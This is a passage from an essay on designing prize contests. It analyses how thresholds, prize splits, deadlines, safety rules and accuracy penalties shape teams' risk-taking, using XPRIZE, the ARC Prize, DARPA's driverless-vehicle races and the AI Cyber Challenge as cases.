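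| Average score after a careful finish | Chance of the prize, careful finish | Chance of the prize, bold change | Value of one more point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 99.9% | 74.8% | $90 |
| 90 | 97.7% | 63.1% | $1,100 |
| 80 | 50.0% | 36.9% | $8,000 |
| 75 | 15.9% | 25.2% | $2,100 |
| 70 | 2.3% | 15.9% | $1,600 |
| 60 | less than 0.1% | 4.8% | $700 |
| 50 | almost 0% | 1.0% | $200 |

The two choices are equally good for a team that expects 77.5. Teams below that level should gamble, and teams above it should not.

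The last column gives the value of raising the average by one point, assuming that the team makes the better of the two choices. It equals

prize × φ((T − m) / s) / s,

where T is the target and m and s are the average and spread of the chosen approach. If another point costs $1,000 of work, the teams expecting 50 and 60 will stop. The team expecting 95 will stop too, since it has almost certainly won already. A single target therefore motivates only the teams that are fairly close to it.

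The sponsor can influence which approach teams choose by setting the target before the contest. A target of 80 strongly favours the bold approach. A target of 70 favours the standard approach, which has a 50% chance of reaching it, compared with 37% for the bold one. The two approaches have equal chances at a target of 72.5, the break-even cut-off for this contest.

Splitting the prize across several targets also discourages gambling. If the sponsor pays each team $25,000 for reaching each of 65, 70, 75 and 80, a standard team earns $38,000 on average and a bold one $32,000. If the sponsor instead pays the whole $100,000 for reaching 80, the standard team earns $2,300 on average and the bold one $15,900. Splitting the prize costs the sponsor more, because it also pays for ordinary results.

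### How much time is left

A team that is far below the target needn't gamble if it has enough time for steady work. Suppose steady work adds 4 points a month with a spread of 2, and bold work adds 2 points a month with a spread of 6. If monthly results are independent, the spread after t months is √t times the monthly spread. A team that has to commit to one way of working should choose the bold one when its distance from the target is more than

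t × [g + s(g − h) / (S − s)],

where g and s are the monthly progress and spread of steady work, and h and S are those of bold work. Here that comes to 5 points for each month left. A team 20 points short would have these chances:

| Months left | Steady work | Bold work |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3% | 40.7% |
| 6 | 79.3% | 29.3% |
| 4 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 8.9% |
| 1 | almost 0% | 0.1% |

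Extending the deadline from three months to six would raise the team's best chance from 9% to 79% and remove its reason to gamble. This works only if the sponsor announces the extension before the team commits to the bold method. But if teams come to expect extensions, they will feel less pressure to meet the original deadline.

### Two flights in two weeks

XPRIZE, an American nonprofit, has run some of the best-known threshold prizes. Its Ansari X Prize offered $10 million to the first privately financed team to fly a three-person craft to an altitude of 100 kilometres twice within two weeks. The offer was due to expire at the end of 2004, and Burt Rutan's company, Scaled Composites, won on 4 October that year with SpaceShipOne, a rocket plane financed by Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft.

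Requiring a second flight makes a lucky success less likely to win. If each flight has an independent 50% chance of success, a craft has a 25% chance of succeeding twice in a row. But if the uncertainty is about whether a new design works at all, and a sound design succeeds on every flight, then a design with a 50% chance of being sound still has a 50% chance of passing. The rule therefore penalises unreliable flights much more than untried designs.

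It also requires at least two dangerous flights and limits the time for repairs between them. On the first prize flight, on 29 September, SpaceShipOne rolled more than two dozen times before the pilot, Mike Melvill, regained control. The team flew again five days later with a different pilot. It had a strong reason to hurry, since missing the time limit would have meant making two more successful flights.

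That doesn't show the prize made the team less careful. SpaceShipOne also had a control problem in June, on a flight that didn't count towards the prize. That flight passed 100 kilometres by just over 100 metres, while the winning flight reached 112 kilometres, although the prize paid nothing for the extra 12.

Allen spent more than twice the value of the prize, so the money alone can't explain the project. The prize may have had more effect on the flight date and the quick second flight than on the decision to build a spacecraft.

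### A main prize that nobody won

In 2007 XPRIZE announced the Google Lunar X Prize, worth up to $30 million. The main prize of $20 million was for the first privately funded team to land a craft on the Moon, move it 500 metres and send back images and video. The original deadline for the full amount was the end of 2012. XPRIZE extended the deadline several times, finally to 31 March 2018, but no team won the main prize.

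XPRIZE added milestone prizes during the contest. In January 2015, it paid five teams a total of $5.25 million for demonstrating landing, mobility or imaging systems on Earth. These prizes rewarded work that teams could finish without a launch, while they were still far from meeting the main target.

Several teams continued after the contest ended. SpaceIL, an Israeli finalist, crashed a lander on the Moon in 2019, and ispace, the company behind the Japanese team Hakuto, crashed one in 2023. So by 2018 these teams had reasons other than the main prize to attempt a landing, but their later attempts don't show whether they would have started without that prize.

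### Paying teams along the way

XPRIZE planned from the start to pay for early progress in its $100 million Carbon Removal contest. *Contingent Prizes in Dynamic Contests* (Lemus and Marshall, 2023) describes a plan to award up to fifteen prizes of $1 million after one year, then $50 million to the winner and $30 million shared among three runners-up. Mati Carbon, which spreads crushed rock on farmland to absorb carbon dioxide, won in April 2025. The three runners-up received $15 million, $8 million and $5 million, and two other teams received $1 million each.

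An early payment can help a team avoid running out of money before the final test, which a larger final prize can't do. But XPRIZE gave the early awards to teams that already looked promising and might have found investors anyway, so the teams' later success doesn't show how much the $1 million helped.

A sponsor can also divide a contest by task. XPRIZE began its $11 million Wildfire competition in 2023 and announced the awardees on 23 September 2026 (XPRIZE, 2026). One track was for detecting fires from space and the other for responding to them autonomously. Separate tracks let a sponsor set a suitable target for each problem, so that teams don't all work on the easier one.

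### Rewarding the leader before the end

None of the XPRIZEs had a comparison group that competed under different rules. Lemus and Marshall provide better evidence on the effect of early prizes, using contests on Kaggle, a website where teams compete to make the most accurate predictions from data. Kaggle shows a public ranking throughout a contest, but sponsors usually award prizes only for the final ranking.

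A team may get discouraged during a contest because the best score is already hard to beat, or because rivals could overtake it later even if it takes the lead now. A hard-to-beat score matters most near the end, and the risk of being overtaken matters most near the beginning. A prize for the leader at the halfway point makes that risk less discouraging, because the leader keeps the money whatever rivals do afterwards, but it leaves less money for the end.

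Lemus and Marshall explain this trade-off with a two-period model. Suppose a team can make one attempt in each half of a contest with a $100,000 prize fund. An attempt in the first half has a 40% chance of winning the halfway prize, and an attempt in either half has a 10% chance of beating the score needed at the end.

| Cost of an attempt | $100,000 at the end | $30,000 halfway and $70,000 at the end |
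|---|---|---|
| $9,000 | Up to two attempts, 19% chance of beating the final score | One attempt, 10% chance |
| $12,000 | No attempts | One attempt, 10% chance |

If an attempt costs $12,000, a team won't try for the final prize alone, because a 10% chance of $100,000 is worth only $10,000. Splitting the prize makes the first attempt worth $19,000. But if an attempt costs $9,000, splitting the prize does harm, because the second attempt is then worth only $7,000 and the team won't try again. Early prizes are most useful when teams would otherwise wait or stay out.

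To see which case is more common, Lemus and Marshall estimated a larger model from 57 Kaggle contests, which averaged 894 players and a prize fund of $30,489. The model covers only the ten best players in each contest, and in it only the leader is paid. They used it to simulate other ways of paying out the same fund, first with a schedule tailored to each contest and then with the same schedule for all of them.

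| Schedule | Change in submissions, tailored | Change in best score, tailored | Change in best score, same everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two prizes for the leader at equal intervals | +13% | +0.017 | +0.016 |
| Six prizes for the leader at equal intervals | +31% | +0.039 | +0.039 |
| Whole fund to the first player past a target | +31% | +0.040 | −0.168 |
| One prize for passing a target and one for the final leader | +37% | +0.047 | +0.010 |

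Score changes are measured in standard deviations of the scores in a contest, so even the largest gain is small. A target works well if the sponsor knows how hard the problem is. When the whole fund depended on the same target in every contest, submissions fell by 85%. Prizes for the leader at fixed times are safer, because somebody is always in the lead. The best common schedule with six prizes had shares of 5%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 25%.

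Lemus and Marshall also calculate that the best simple schedule could match the final-ranking prize with 52% of the money. The saving is this large partly because money has little effect on the best score in this model. Under the combined schedule in the last row, halving the fund lowers the best score by only about 0.05 standard deviations.

The best possible schedule could be calculated exactly for much shorter simulated contests. Its advantage over a final-ranking prize was larger when the score to beat started high, and smaller in the longer of these contests, where rivals had more time to overtake an early leader.

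Their experiment tested two of the alternatives directly. They recruited 405 students and divided them into 81 groups of five, each of which competed for $100 in gift cards. Over 11 days, the students had to predict the values of an unknown function. The researchers randomly assigned 27 groups to each of three schedules:

- $100 for the final leader.
- $30 for the leader after nine days and $70 for the final leader.
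- $30 for the first player to bring the prediction error below 0.15 and $70 for the final leader.

The prize for reaching a target reduced the best entry's error by 0.054, from an average of about 0.18 to 0.13. The reduction was statistically significant, but the data are consistent with anything from almost no improvement to about twice as much. The prize for leading after nine days made no clear difference to the best entry.

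Neither schedule clearly changed the total number of submissions, though both seem to have changed when groups submitted. Groups with a prize on day nine submitted more than the others before that day and less afterwards. Groups with a target submitted more in the first four days.

The researchers set the target at the median winning score from a contest they had already run on the same problem. Most sponsors have no such contest to draw on. A sponsor facing a new problem could run a small trial first to set the target, or instead pay whoever is leading at fixed times.

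Other evidence favours a single final prize. Lemus and Marshall cite a two-stage laboratory experiment by Klein and Schmutzler (2021) in which one prize at the end produced 41% more effort than intermediate prizes.

Players in the Kaggle model choose whether to submit, but not how much risk to take, so its results don't show whether interim prizes encourage risk-taking. The cut-off argument is a reason to think they could, because each interim prize adds a deadline at which trailing teams may need luck to win.

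### The ARC Prize moves away from a single target

The organisers of the 2024 ARC Prize set a target far beyond what teams could do. In each ARC-AGI task, a system is given a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that connects each pair, then apply it to a new grid. The organisers offered $600,000 for a score of 85%. The paper *ARC-AGI-2* reports that the best private score that year was 55.5%, by the team MindsAI.

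In 2025 the organisers raised the prize to $700,000 but also introduced a harder set of tasks, ARC-AGI-2. The best score fell to 24%, far below the unchanged target of 85%. Up to five teams scoring above the target would have shared the prize.

ARC Prize (2025) reported nearly as many teams and entries as the year before, although by the earlier calculation a target this distant should give teams almost no reason to work. Teams could still win part of the $50,000 for the top five scores or the $75,000 for research papers, as well as publicity. The first prize for a paper was $50,000, twice the first prize for a score. It went to Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau for a paper on a very small model that, according to *ARC Prize 2025*, scored only 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

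For 2026, the organisers made much more of the ARC-AGI-2 money independent of the 85% target. They also changed how the money was divided after announcing a plan in March. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* gives the March plan, and a later version gives the June rules.

| Part of the $700,000 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prizes by rank | $500,000 for five places | $275,000 for eight places |
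| First and second place | $425,000 and $50,000 | $75,000 and $50,000 |
| Judged grand prize | None | $275,000 for the best write-up |
| Bonus for the first solution to reach 85% | $200,000 | $150,000 |

In March, finishing first instead of second was worth $375,000. By June the difference was $25,000, so a team in second place had much less reason to risk its position. The judged prize depended on six equally weighted criteria, so a team could also gain by explaining its method well.

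The results came out on 4 December 2026. Four teams passed 85% on the private test, according to Paktechstan, a technology news site reporting on ARC Prize's announcement. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%. The four teams shared a $150,000 bonus, and Chen won about $450,000 across the score and paper contests.

These payments fit the June rules better than the March plan. Under the June rules, Chen would receive $75,000 for first place, $275,000 for the grand prize and $37,500 as an equal share of the bonus. Second place in the separate ARC-AGI-3 contest would add $15,000, for a total of $402,500, and a paper award could account for the rest. Under the March plan, the total would be about $490,000 before any paper award.

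The terms of the bonus and the grand prize remain uncertain. The June rules offered the bonus only to the first solution above 85%. Paktechstan also says that a score of 85% unlocked the grand prize, whereas the June rules awarded it for the best write-up. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms that Chen won the grand prize, but Chen's score was above 85%, so the result fits either rule. ARC Prize's general rules also allowed the organisers to give more or fewer awards than planned.

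### What the ARC money may have changed

The top score rose from 24% to 91% in the year the organisers changed the prizes, but the AI models available to entrants also improved. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public ranking for ARC-AGI-2. It used an open-source language model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which Frieder compressed to run without internet access on four graphics processors. Frieder attributes the result to the combined effect of many design and training choices.

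The contest probably influenced the form of the solutions more than their scores. Entrants had to publish their code and work within the contest's computing limits. Companies selling access to large models would have had little reason to do either. Without the contest, teams might have reached similar scores, but they would probably have produced fewer inexpensive, public systems that others could reuse.

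Paktechstan reports that participation also grew, with 8,466 teams and 98,208 entries across the two 2026 contests, roughly six times as many of both as in the single 2025 contest. The organisers had added a contest and doubled the total fund, and better AI tools had made entries easier to produce, so the totals don't show how much each change contributed.

The ARC-AGI-3 contest offered $700,000 for a score of 100%. The winning team, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%, so that prize remained unclaimed. The contest also had two milestone rounds, and in each the three best published entries earned $25,000, $10,000 and $2,500.

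A leader who publishes early may help rivals catch up. The first milestone prize was $25,000, the same as the difference between the prizes for first and second place in the final ranking, so it roughly compensated for that risk. It did not compensate a team that thought it could reach 100%, because a rival might use the published code to get there first.

Tufa Labs won the first milestone round in June and still came first in the final contest. ARC Prize reported that Tufa Labs' entry wrote and ran code to play each game. The teams in second and third place both built on the organisers' template, used the same language model and chose moves in much the same way. The organisers then encouraged newcomers to copy a template or one of the winning entries. Copying helps new teams start quickly, but it can reduce the number of methods in the contest. A sponsor that wants variety could reserve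 part of each milestone round for entries that use a different method from the current leader's.

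## Writing safety and accuracy into the rules of the DARPA challenges

A team that enters a dangerous vehicle or a doubtful answer usually bears only part of the harm if it goes wrong. Prize schedules and deadlines can discourage gambling, but they don't separate harmless failures from harmful ones. A sponsor can do that with rules that bar dangerous entries, take points off careless ones or let officials stop a run. DARPA, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, used all three kinds of rule in its races for driverless vehicles and in a software-security contest that ended in 2025.

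### Racing across the desert

In 2004, DARPA offered $1 million for the fastest driverless vehicle to cross part of the Mojave Desert within ten hours. DARPA's *Rules* offered no other prizes, so the contest was winner-take-all with a threshold. No vehicle finished, and the best covered 7.32 miles. DARPA doubled the prize and held another race in October 2005. According to Scientific American's *Innovations from a Robot Rally*, five vehicles finished the 132-mile course, four of them within ten hours. Stanford University's Stanley won in six hours and 53 minutes.

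A prize for speed gives teams some reason to be careful, since a vehicle that crashes wins nothing. But the team loses the same prize whether its vehicle ends up in a ditch or hits somebody. DARPA handled danger to people separately from the scoring. A revision of its *Rules* no longer required teams to supply a safety vehicle or an emergency-stop system, and made DARPA responsible for overseeing every vehicle on the route. Teams therefore couldn't save money by building a poor stop system.

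During the 2005 race, officials paused vehicles to keep them from bunching up at difficult spots. Popular Science's *Live Reports from the 2005 Darpa Grand Challenge* (2005) explained that paused time did not count against a team. This is a good rule for any precaution that the sponsor controls, because officials can take the precaution freely without changing who wins. The rule requires accurate timekeeping. The contest's website at first showed Carnegie Mellon University's Sandstorm finishing two minutes faster than Stanley, but the final times put Sandstorm nearly twelve minutes behind.

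DARPA also excluded most vehicles before the race. *DARPA Grand Challenge (2005)*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, reports 195 applicants, of whom 43 reached the qualifying event and 23 the race. DARPA staff first visited the teams and timed their vehicles over 200 metres, which took Sandstorm about 26 seconds, according to Carnegie Mellon. At the qualifying event, vehicles had to complete several runs past obstacles. Misaligned sensors caused a Jeep with eleven laser scanners to run over hay bales there and catch fire, and it didn't get to race.

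### One fast vehicle and one cautious vehicle

The main gamble left to the teams was how fast to drive. Before the 2004 race, Chris Urmson of Carnegie Mellon compared his team's strategy to the tortoise's in the fable. Machine Design's *GPS and perception sensors guide the Red Team's driverless desert racer* gave the vehicle's expected average speed as about 25 miles an hour. That proved very optimistic, since Stanley won the following year's race at an average of 19.1 miles an hour.

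Carnegie Mellon entered two vehicles, Sandstorm and H1ghlander, in the 2005 challenge. DARPA gave teams the route two hours before the start, with speed limits and the width of the permitted corridor. Carnegie Mellon's software calculated a safe speed for every curve and capped speeds at limits based on months of desert trials. Human editors then marked sections near gates and washouts as slow, and paved roads and dry lake beds as fast. Finally, the team's leader, William Whittaker, decided how long each vehicle should take, giving Sandstorm 7.0 hours and H1ghlander only 6.3, and the software adjusted the speeds to match.

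Carnegie Mellon deliberately ran one faster and one more cautious vehicle. Whittaker told Watzman, who wrote the university's report on the race, that Sandstorm's strategy was to "creep for a reliable finish" and H1ghlander's was to "cruise for an easy win". H1ghlander would have beaten Stanley by 35 minutes if it had kept to its plan, but it struggled on a climb and finished 56 minutes behind schedule. Sandstorm finished five minutes behind schedule, but would have lost to Stanley by seven minutes even if it had been on time.

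The value of entering one fast vehicle and one cautious one depends on how likely they are to fail together. Suppose a fast vehicle finishes half the time and a cautious one 80% of the time. The only rival finishes 60% of the time, and it is slower than a fast vehicle but faster than a cautious one. If all failures are independent, two fast vehicles give the team a 75% chance of winning, compared with 66% for one of each. But Sandstorm and H1ghlander used the same kind of laser mounting and the same planning software, so their failures may not have been independent. Suppose instead that two fast vehicles always fail together, and that anything that stops the cautious vehicle would also stop a fast one. Then two fast vehicles give the team a 50% chance of winning, compared with 62% for one of each.

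The Stanford team left part of the decision about speed to Stanley's software, which accelerated the vehicle whenever it detected a smooth road extending into the distance. The team's leader, Sebastian Thrun, considered this one of the vehicle's key advantages. A team whose vehicle can detect when speed is safe doesn't have to choose one level of caution for the whole course.

### Scoring how well a vehicle drives

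The 2007 race, the Urban Challenge, put driverless vehicles among cars with human drivers on a former air force base in California. Under the original terms, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Bots to take on urban driving*, the fastest vehicle to complete a 60-mile course in less than six hours would win $2 million. Vehicles also had to obey California's traffic laws.

DARPA received 89 applications, invited 35 teams to the qualifying event, and chose 11 of them as finalists. A team from Princeton University had trouble with its brakes and did not reach the final. In PAVE's *2007 Urban Challenge*, the team recalls passing the basic emergency-stop test only minutes before the time limit.

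Judges decided the winner by combining finishing time with the quality of the driving. A vehicle that finished first but kept rolling through stop signs would probably not have won, according to MIT Technology Review's *Champion Robot Car Declared* (2007). After studying data from the vehicles, score sheets and video, the judges announced the next day that Carnegie Mellon's Boss had won. DARPA states that Boss also crossed the line first, 19 minutes ahead of Stanford's Junior, but MIT Technology Review reports that Junior arrived first.

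Because the driving was scored, dangerous behaviour reduced a team's chance of winning. That doesn't deter a team with no chance left, so officials still needed the power to stop a vehicle. Six of the eleven vehicles finished, including Cornell University's Skynet and MIT's Talos, which had collided with each other on the course. A collision therefore did not automatically end a vehicle's race.

### Whether safety tests discourage gambling

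The ten-team contest shows that a safety test can remove dangerous entries without changing how boldly teams work. Suppose the sponsor offers a single prize and disqualifies any entry that scores below 60 in the final. A lone bold team still has a 20.8% chance of winning, because an entry scoring below 60 would have lost anyway.

Separate qualifying runs can be more effective. A bold entry has a 63% chance of scoring at least 60 in a given run, and a standard entry has a 98% chance. If results vary independently from run to run, one compulsory qualifying run reduces the lone bold team's chance of winning to 13%, which is still higher than the 10% it would have with the standard approach. Two compulsory runs reduce it to 8%, so the team would do better with the standard approach.

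Qualifying runs, like the second flight required by the Ansari X Prize, don't discourage a team from gambling on a design that performs the same every time. With such a design, the bold team would still have a 20.8% chance when it makes its choice.

The sponsor could also charge teams for failures. Going bold brings a lone team an extra $108,000 on average and makes a score below 60 about 35 percentage points more likely, so a charge of about $312,000 per failure would cancel the advantage. If the sponsor wants teams to weigh the danger without giving up bold work altogether, it should instead set the charge equal to its estimate of the harm a failure would cause outside the contest.

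Few teams would agree to pay such a sum after losing, but a sponsor that funds its finalists could withhold part of the funding until they finish safely. The funding can be large enough for this. In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, each of the seven finalists received $2 million to prepare for the final, according to Trail of Bits, a security company that was one of the finalists.

### The accuracy multiplier

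The AI Cyber Challenge asked teams to build systems that find and repair security flaws in software without human help. DARPA (2025) offered $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million to the top three teams in the final. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the results using the contest's records and discussions with the teams. The final ran for about 143 hours and included 48 scored challenges, each based on real software.

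A wrong answer in AIxCC couldn't injure anyone, but it could waste software maintainers' time. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) therefore awarded points for useful entries and penalized inaccurate ones.

| Entry | Most points it could earn |
|---|---|
| A proof that a flaw exists | 2 |
| A patch that repairs a flaw | 6 |
| A correct judgement on whether somebody else's report of a flaw is genuine | 1 |
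| A bundle that correctly links a proof with its patch | 4 |

A bundle that also included a report could earn up to 7 points. Proofs, patches and judgements lost value over time, falling to half at the deadline.

The penalty depends on the team's accuracy in each challenge:

r = accurate entries / (accurate entries + inaccurate entries).

The share of inaccurate entries is then 1 − r. DARPA raised this share to the fourth power and subtracted the result from 1 to get the accuracy multiplier:

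challenge score = points earned × [1 − (1 − r)⁴].

At 50% accuracy, (1 − r)⁴ is 0.5⁴, or 0.0625, so the team loses about 6% of its points for that challenge. At 40% accuracy, it is 0.6⁴, or 0.1296, so the team loses about 13%.

| Accuracy | Share of points lost |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01% |
| 75% | 0.4% |
| 60% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 6.3% |
| 40% | 13.0% |
| 25% | 31.6% |
| 10% | 65.6% |

Because of the fourth power, occasional mistakes barely lower a team's score, but frequent ones lower it sharply. Zhang and colleagues explain that the organisers wanted teams to try new methods without flooding the contest with bad entries. Some failures counted neither for nor against a team, including duplicate proofs, which can help in testing patches, and patches that built correctly but failed a functional test, since programmers often have to revise a patch after such a test.

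Trail of Bits' *Our thoughts on AIxCC's competition format* (2024) describes an earlier scoring plan, in which an accuracy multiplier applied to a system's overall score. In the final, DARPA applied the multiplier to each challenge separately, so a mistake could reduce only the points from that challenge.

### When one more speculative entry pays

A team could submit a patch for a suspected flaw without first proving the flaw existed. Whether this was worthwhile depended on the probability p that the patch was correct.

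Suppose the team has a accurate and b inaccurate entries in a challenge, and has earned S points before the multiplier. The patch will add V points if it is right. Writing M(a, b) for the multiplier, which equals 1 − (b / (a + b))⁴, the team should submit the patch if p is greater than

[S × M(a, b) − S × M(a, b + 1)] / [(S + V) × M(a + 1, b) − S × M(a, b + 1)].

The numerator is what the team loses if the patch is wrong, and the denominator is the difference between its score with a correct patch and its score with a wrong one.

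For example, a team that has proved one flaw, patched it and bundled the proof with the patch has three accurate entries and up to 12 points. The table shows the effect of submitting another patch worth 6 points.

| Inaccurate entries so far | Current score | Score if the patch is wrong | Score if it is right | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 11.95 | 18.00 | 0.8% |
| 1 | 11.95 | 11.69 | 17.97 | 4.1% |
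| 2 | 11.69 | 11.25 | 17.78 | 6.8% |
| 4 | 10.72 | 10.17 | 16.88 | 8.2% |
| 10 | 7.80 | 7.43 | 13.31 | 6.3% |

In this example, a patch with a 10% chance of being right is therefore worth submitting however many mistakes the team has already made. If the patch is worth only 3 points because the deadline has arrived, the break-even chance is at most about 14%.

The break-even chance falls again after the fourth mistake because each further mistake costs less. In a challenge with many entries, one more wrong entry costs roughly

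4 × r² × (1 − r)³ × average points per accurate entry.

The penalty for one more inaccurate entry is highest at 40% accuracy, where it equals about 14% of the points from an average accurate entry. A team whose accuracy is well below 40% therefore has less reason to be careful than a team at 40%.

A team with no accurate entries in a challenge has no points to lose, so any patch with some chance of being right is worth submitting. Earlier mistakes reduce the points a later success earns but can't push the score for the challenge below zero.

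These calculations are about average points, but the teams were competing for places. A team that knew it was just behind a rival and far ahead of the next team might reasonably submit patches with an even lower chance of success. However, teams had no access to their systems during the final, so they had to choose a policy beforehand.

### Teams that waited and teams that guessed

Shortly before DARPA announced the results, Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* used interviews with each team to compare the finalists' policies for submitting patches. Trail of Bits, Shellphish and Team Atlanta never submitted a patch without a proof. Theori, a security company, planned to submit up to two speculative patches for every one it had confirmed with a proof. This account of Theori is a competitor's interpretation of the interviews, but Zhang and colleagues also found that Theori could submit unproven patches,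 as could Fuzzing Brain and Lacrosse. All three held these patches back for a while. Theori waited at least 45 minutes and also checked how well its proven patches had done.

| Team | Could submit unproven patches | Patch accuracy | Points lost to the multiplier | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | No | 84% | 0.4 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | No | 79% | 0.6 | 219.4 |
| Theori | Yes | 32% | 16.3 | 210.7 |
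| Fuzzing Brain | Yes | 23% | 13.5 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | No | 100% | 0.1 | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | No | 75% | 0.3 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | Yes | 33% | 1.1 | 9.6 |

Before penalties, Theori led Trail of Bits by 227.0 points to 220.0. It then lost 16.3 points to penalties and finished third, which paid $1.5 million less than second. Theori would have kept second place if it had lost less than 7.6 points.

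Theori's planned ratio of speculative patches doesn't by itself explain the size of its accuracy penalty, so speculation may not be what kept it out of second place. If Theori had submitted two speculative patches for each flaw that it had proved, patched and bundled, and every speculative patch had been wrong, its accuracy would have been 60% and it would have lost 2.6% of its points, but it actually lost 7.2%.

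Zhang and colleagues trace Theori's low patch accuracy to bursts of invalid patches on one or two challenges. They think the system probably generated patches in parallel without removing enough duplicates. About 38% of Theori's proofs also failed, which was unrelated to speculative patching.

Theori's speculative patches also earned points. Team Atlanta credits Theori with three correct patches that had no proof, together worth between 9 and about 17 points before the multiplier, depending on when Theori submitted them. The published totals don't show how many of Theori's wrong patches were speculative, but the policy may well have gained at least as many points as it lost. Theori might have finished second by keeping the policy and fixing its other errors.

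Team Atlanta could also generate patches without proofs, but after long debate and internal tests it chose not to submit any. This helped its accuracy but had little effect on the result. It won by 173 points, and would still have won easily if the multiplier had cut its score by the same share as Theori's. The multiplier changed the rankings only by swapping second and third place.

Team Atlanta gained most of its lead because its entry kept running. The team had built several largely independent systems so that a failure in one would not stop the others. Zhang and colleagues divide the final into seven phases, and show that Trail of Bits' system stopped after the third and Theori's after the fourth. They estimate that a system reliably applying basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

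Adding up results from many tasks also favours reliable methods. If the ten-team contest ranked teams by their average score over 48 independent tasks, good and bad luck would mostly cancel out, so a bold team would beat even one standard rival only about 1% of the time. But averaging does not protect against a fault that stops the whole system, which is why staying operational mattered so much.

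### Excluding, deducting or multiplying

Exclusion is the right response to a danger that no score could justify, such as a vehicle that doesn't stop on command. It is also useful against tricks that the sponsor can't list in advance. In its scoring guide, DARPA warned teams against exploiting the scoring formula without fixing flaws, which gave the organisers grounds to act against a team that tried to gain from guesses that carried no penalty. Exclusion is too severe for ordinary mistakes, and teams may dispute a rule that leaves much to the organisers' judgement.

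A fixed deduction is easier than a multiplier to match to the harm an error does. Suppose a correct patch saves a maintainer five hours and a wrong one wastes one hour. Submitting a patch does more good than harm if its chance of being right is above 1 in 6, or about 17%. If a correct patch earns 6 points, the sponsor should deduct 1.2 points for a wrong one, because a team will then break even at the same 17%. The break-even chances in the multiplier example were less than half as high, at most about 8% for a patch at full value. Benchmarks can also use a fixed deduction for wrong answers.

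DARPA did deduct points for incorrect bundles. A team that linked a genuine proof to a working patch for a different flaw could lose as many points as a correct link earned, so a link was worth submitting only if the team was at least 50% sure of it. Of the 99 bundles submitted, 91 were correct, compared with only about half of the 202 patches that counted towards accuracy. This comparison exaggerates the effect of the deduction, because most teams built their patches from proofs and already knew which belonged together.

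A multiplier is convenient when the sponsor doesn't know how many correct answers there will be. DARPA could use the same formula for a challenge with one flaw and a challenge with eight. But a multiplier takes the most points from teams with high scores and none from a team with no points. A sponsor could correct this by adding a small fixed deduction for each wrong entry and letting scores fall below zero.

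### Who checks the entries

A penalty for errors works only if somebody finds the errors. DARPA checked entries automatically and audited them after the round. A patch counted as a repair only if it withstood every proof of the same flaw from the organisers or any team. Trail of Bits pointed out that a team could therefore lower a rival's accuracy by finding a proof that broke the rival's patch. This gave teams a reason to check each other's patches.

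Automatic checks still miss many bad patches. In a laboratory test, Zhang and colleagues gave two existing AI patching agents the software flaws from the contest to repair. Human reviewers rejected 46 of the 110 patches (42%) that had passed every automatic check. Some of the rejected patches only hid the symptom, and others changed what the software did. The review took two person-weeks.

A sponsor that can't review every entry can review a random sample. If it examines one entry in five and deducts five times as much for each error it finds, the average deduction stays the same. However, this adds luck to the ranking, so it works poorly when teams submit only a few entries each.

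### What rehearsals catch

DARPA held three compulsory but unscored rounds in April, May and June 2025, before the scored round began at the end of June. During these rounds, Team Atlanta ran into usage limits and unexplained outages at its AI providers, and prepared its system to handle them. Theori (2025) found that its main failures were in the supporting code, not in its overall approach. Rehearsals are good for finding such problems because they often appear only when a system works with the organisers' equipment.

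The rehearsals did not catch every fault. Besides the systems that stopped during the final, Lacrosse's system crashed after generating more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw, and a bug in 42-b3yond-6ug's submission software left the team with only 14.2 points for patches. At least one rehearsal should run as long as the final and under as heavy a load, since some faults take days to appear.

A sponsor can also use a rehearsal to test the penalty. It should calculate the ranking with and without the penalty and tell each team how many points it would have lost for its mistakes. This could reveal problems like Theori's bursts of invalid patches while there is still time to fix them.

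### Signs that a penalty is too low or too high

If the penalty for wrong entries is too low, teams near the top will submit many of them and leave users to sort them out. Theori submitted about two wrong patches for every right one and still won $1.5 million. Whether that was too many depends on how much work a wrong patch would make for a maintainer, so the sponsor should estimate this before choosing a scoring formula.

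If a penalty is too high, teams will hold back entries that would have been useful on average. The sponsor won't see these entries in the results, so it has to ask teams what they withheld and how likely those entries were to be right. It has good reason to ask when a team has switched off a working feature, as Team Atlanta did with its unproven patches.

Teams may also hold back because they misjudge the formula. During the final, the organisers sent out 13 reports of possible flaws for the teams to assess. 42-b3yond-6ug assessed all of them and got ten right, and the multiplier lowered its score by only 0.3 points over the whole contest. Trail of Bits assessed just one. Its system had stopped before six of the reports arrived, but it also skipped most of the others, even though a wrong answer would usually have lowered its score very little. A sponsor can prevent some of this excess caution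 by publishing a table of break-even chances next to the formula.

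## Running leaderboards in the Netflix Prize and on Kaggle

Finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge had to commit to their policies beforehand and then wait for the result. In most online prediction contests, teams can submit entries for months, get a score for each one and compare it with everyone else's on a public leaderboard. Seeing the ranking can change how much risk teams take, because a trailing team has a reason to gamble only if it knows it is behind. If neither team in the earlier two-team example knew which of them was ten points ahead, a team facing a cautious rival would win 50% of the time by playing safe and about 40% of the time by being bold. Hiding the ranking would therefore give both teams a reason to play safe.

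Teams can also use a leaderboard to find out whose methods are worth copying. And because every score reveals a little about the test data, they can overfit, which means tuning their entries to that data without getting better at the real task.

### A million dollars for a 10% improvement

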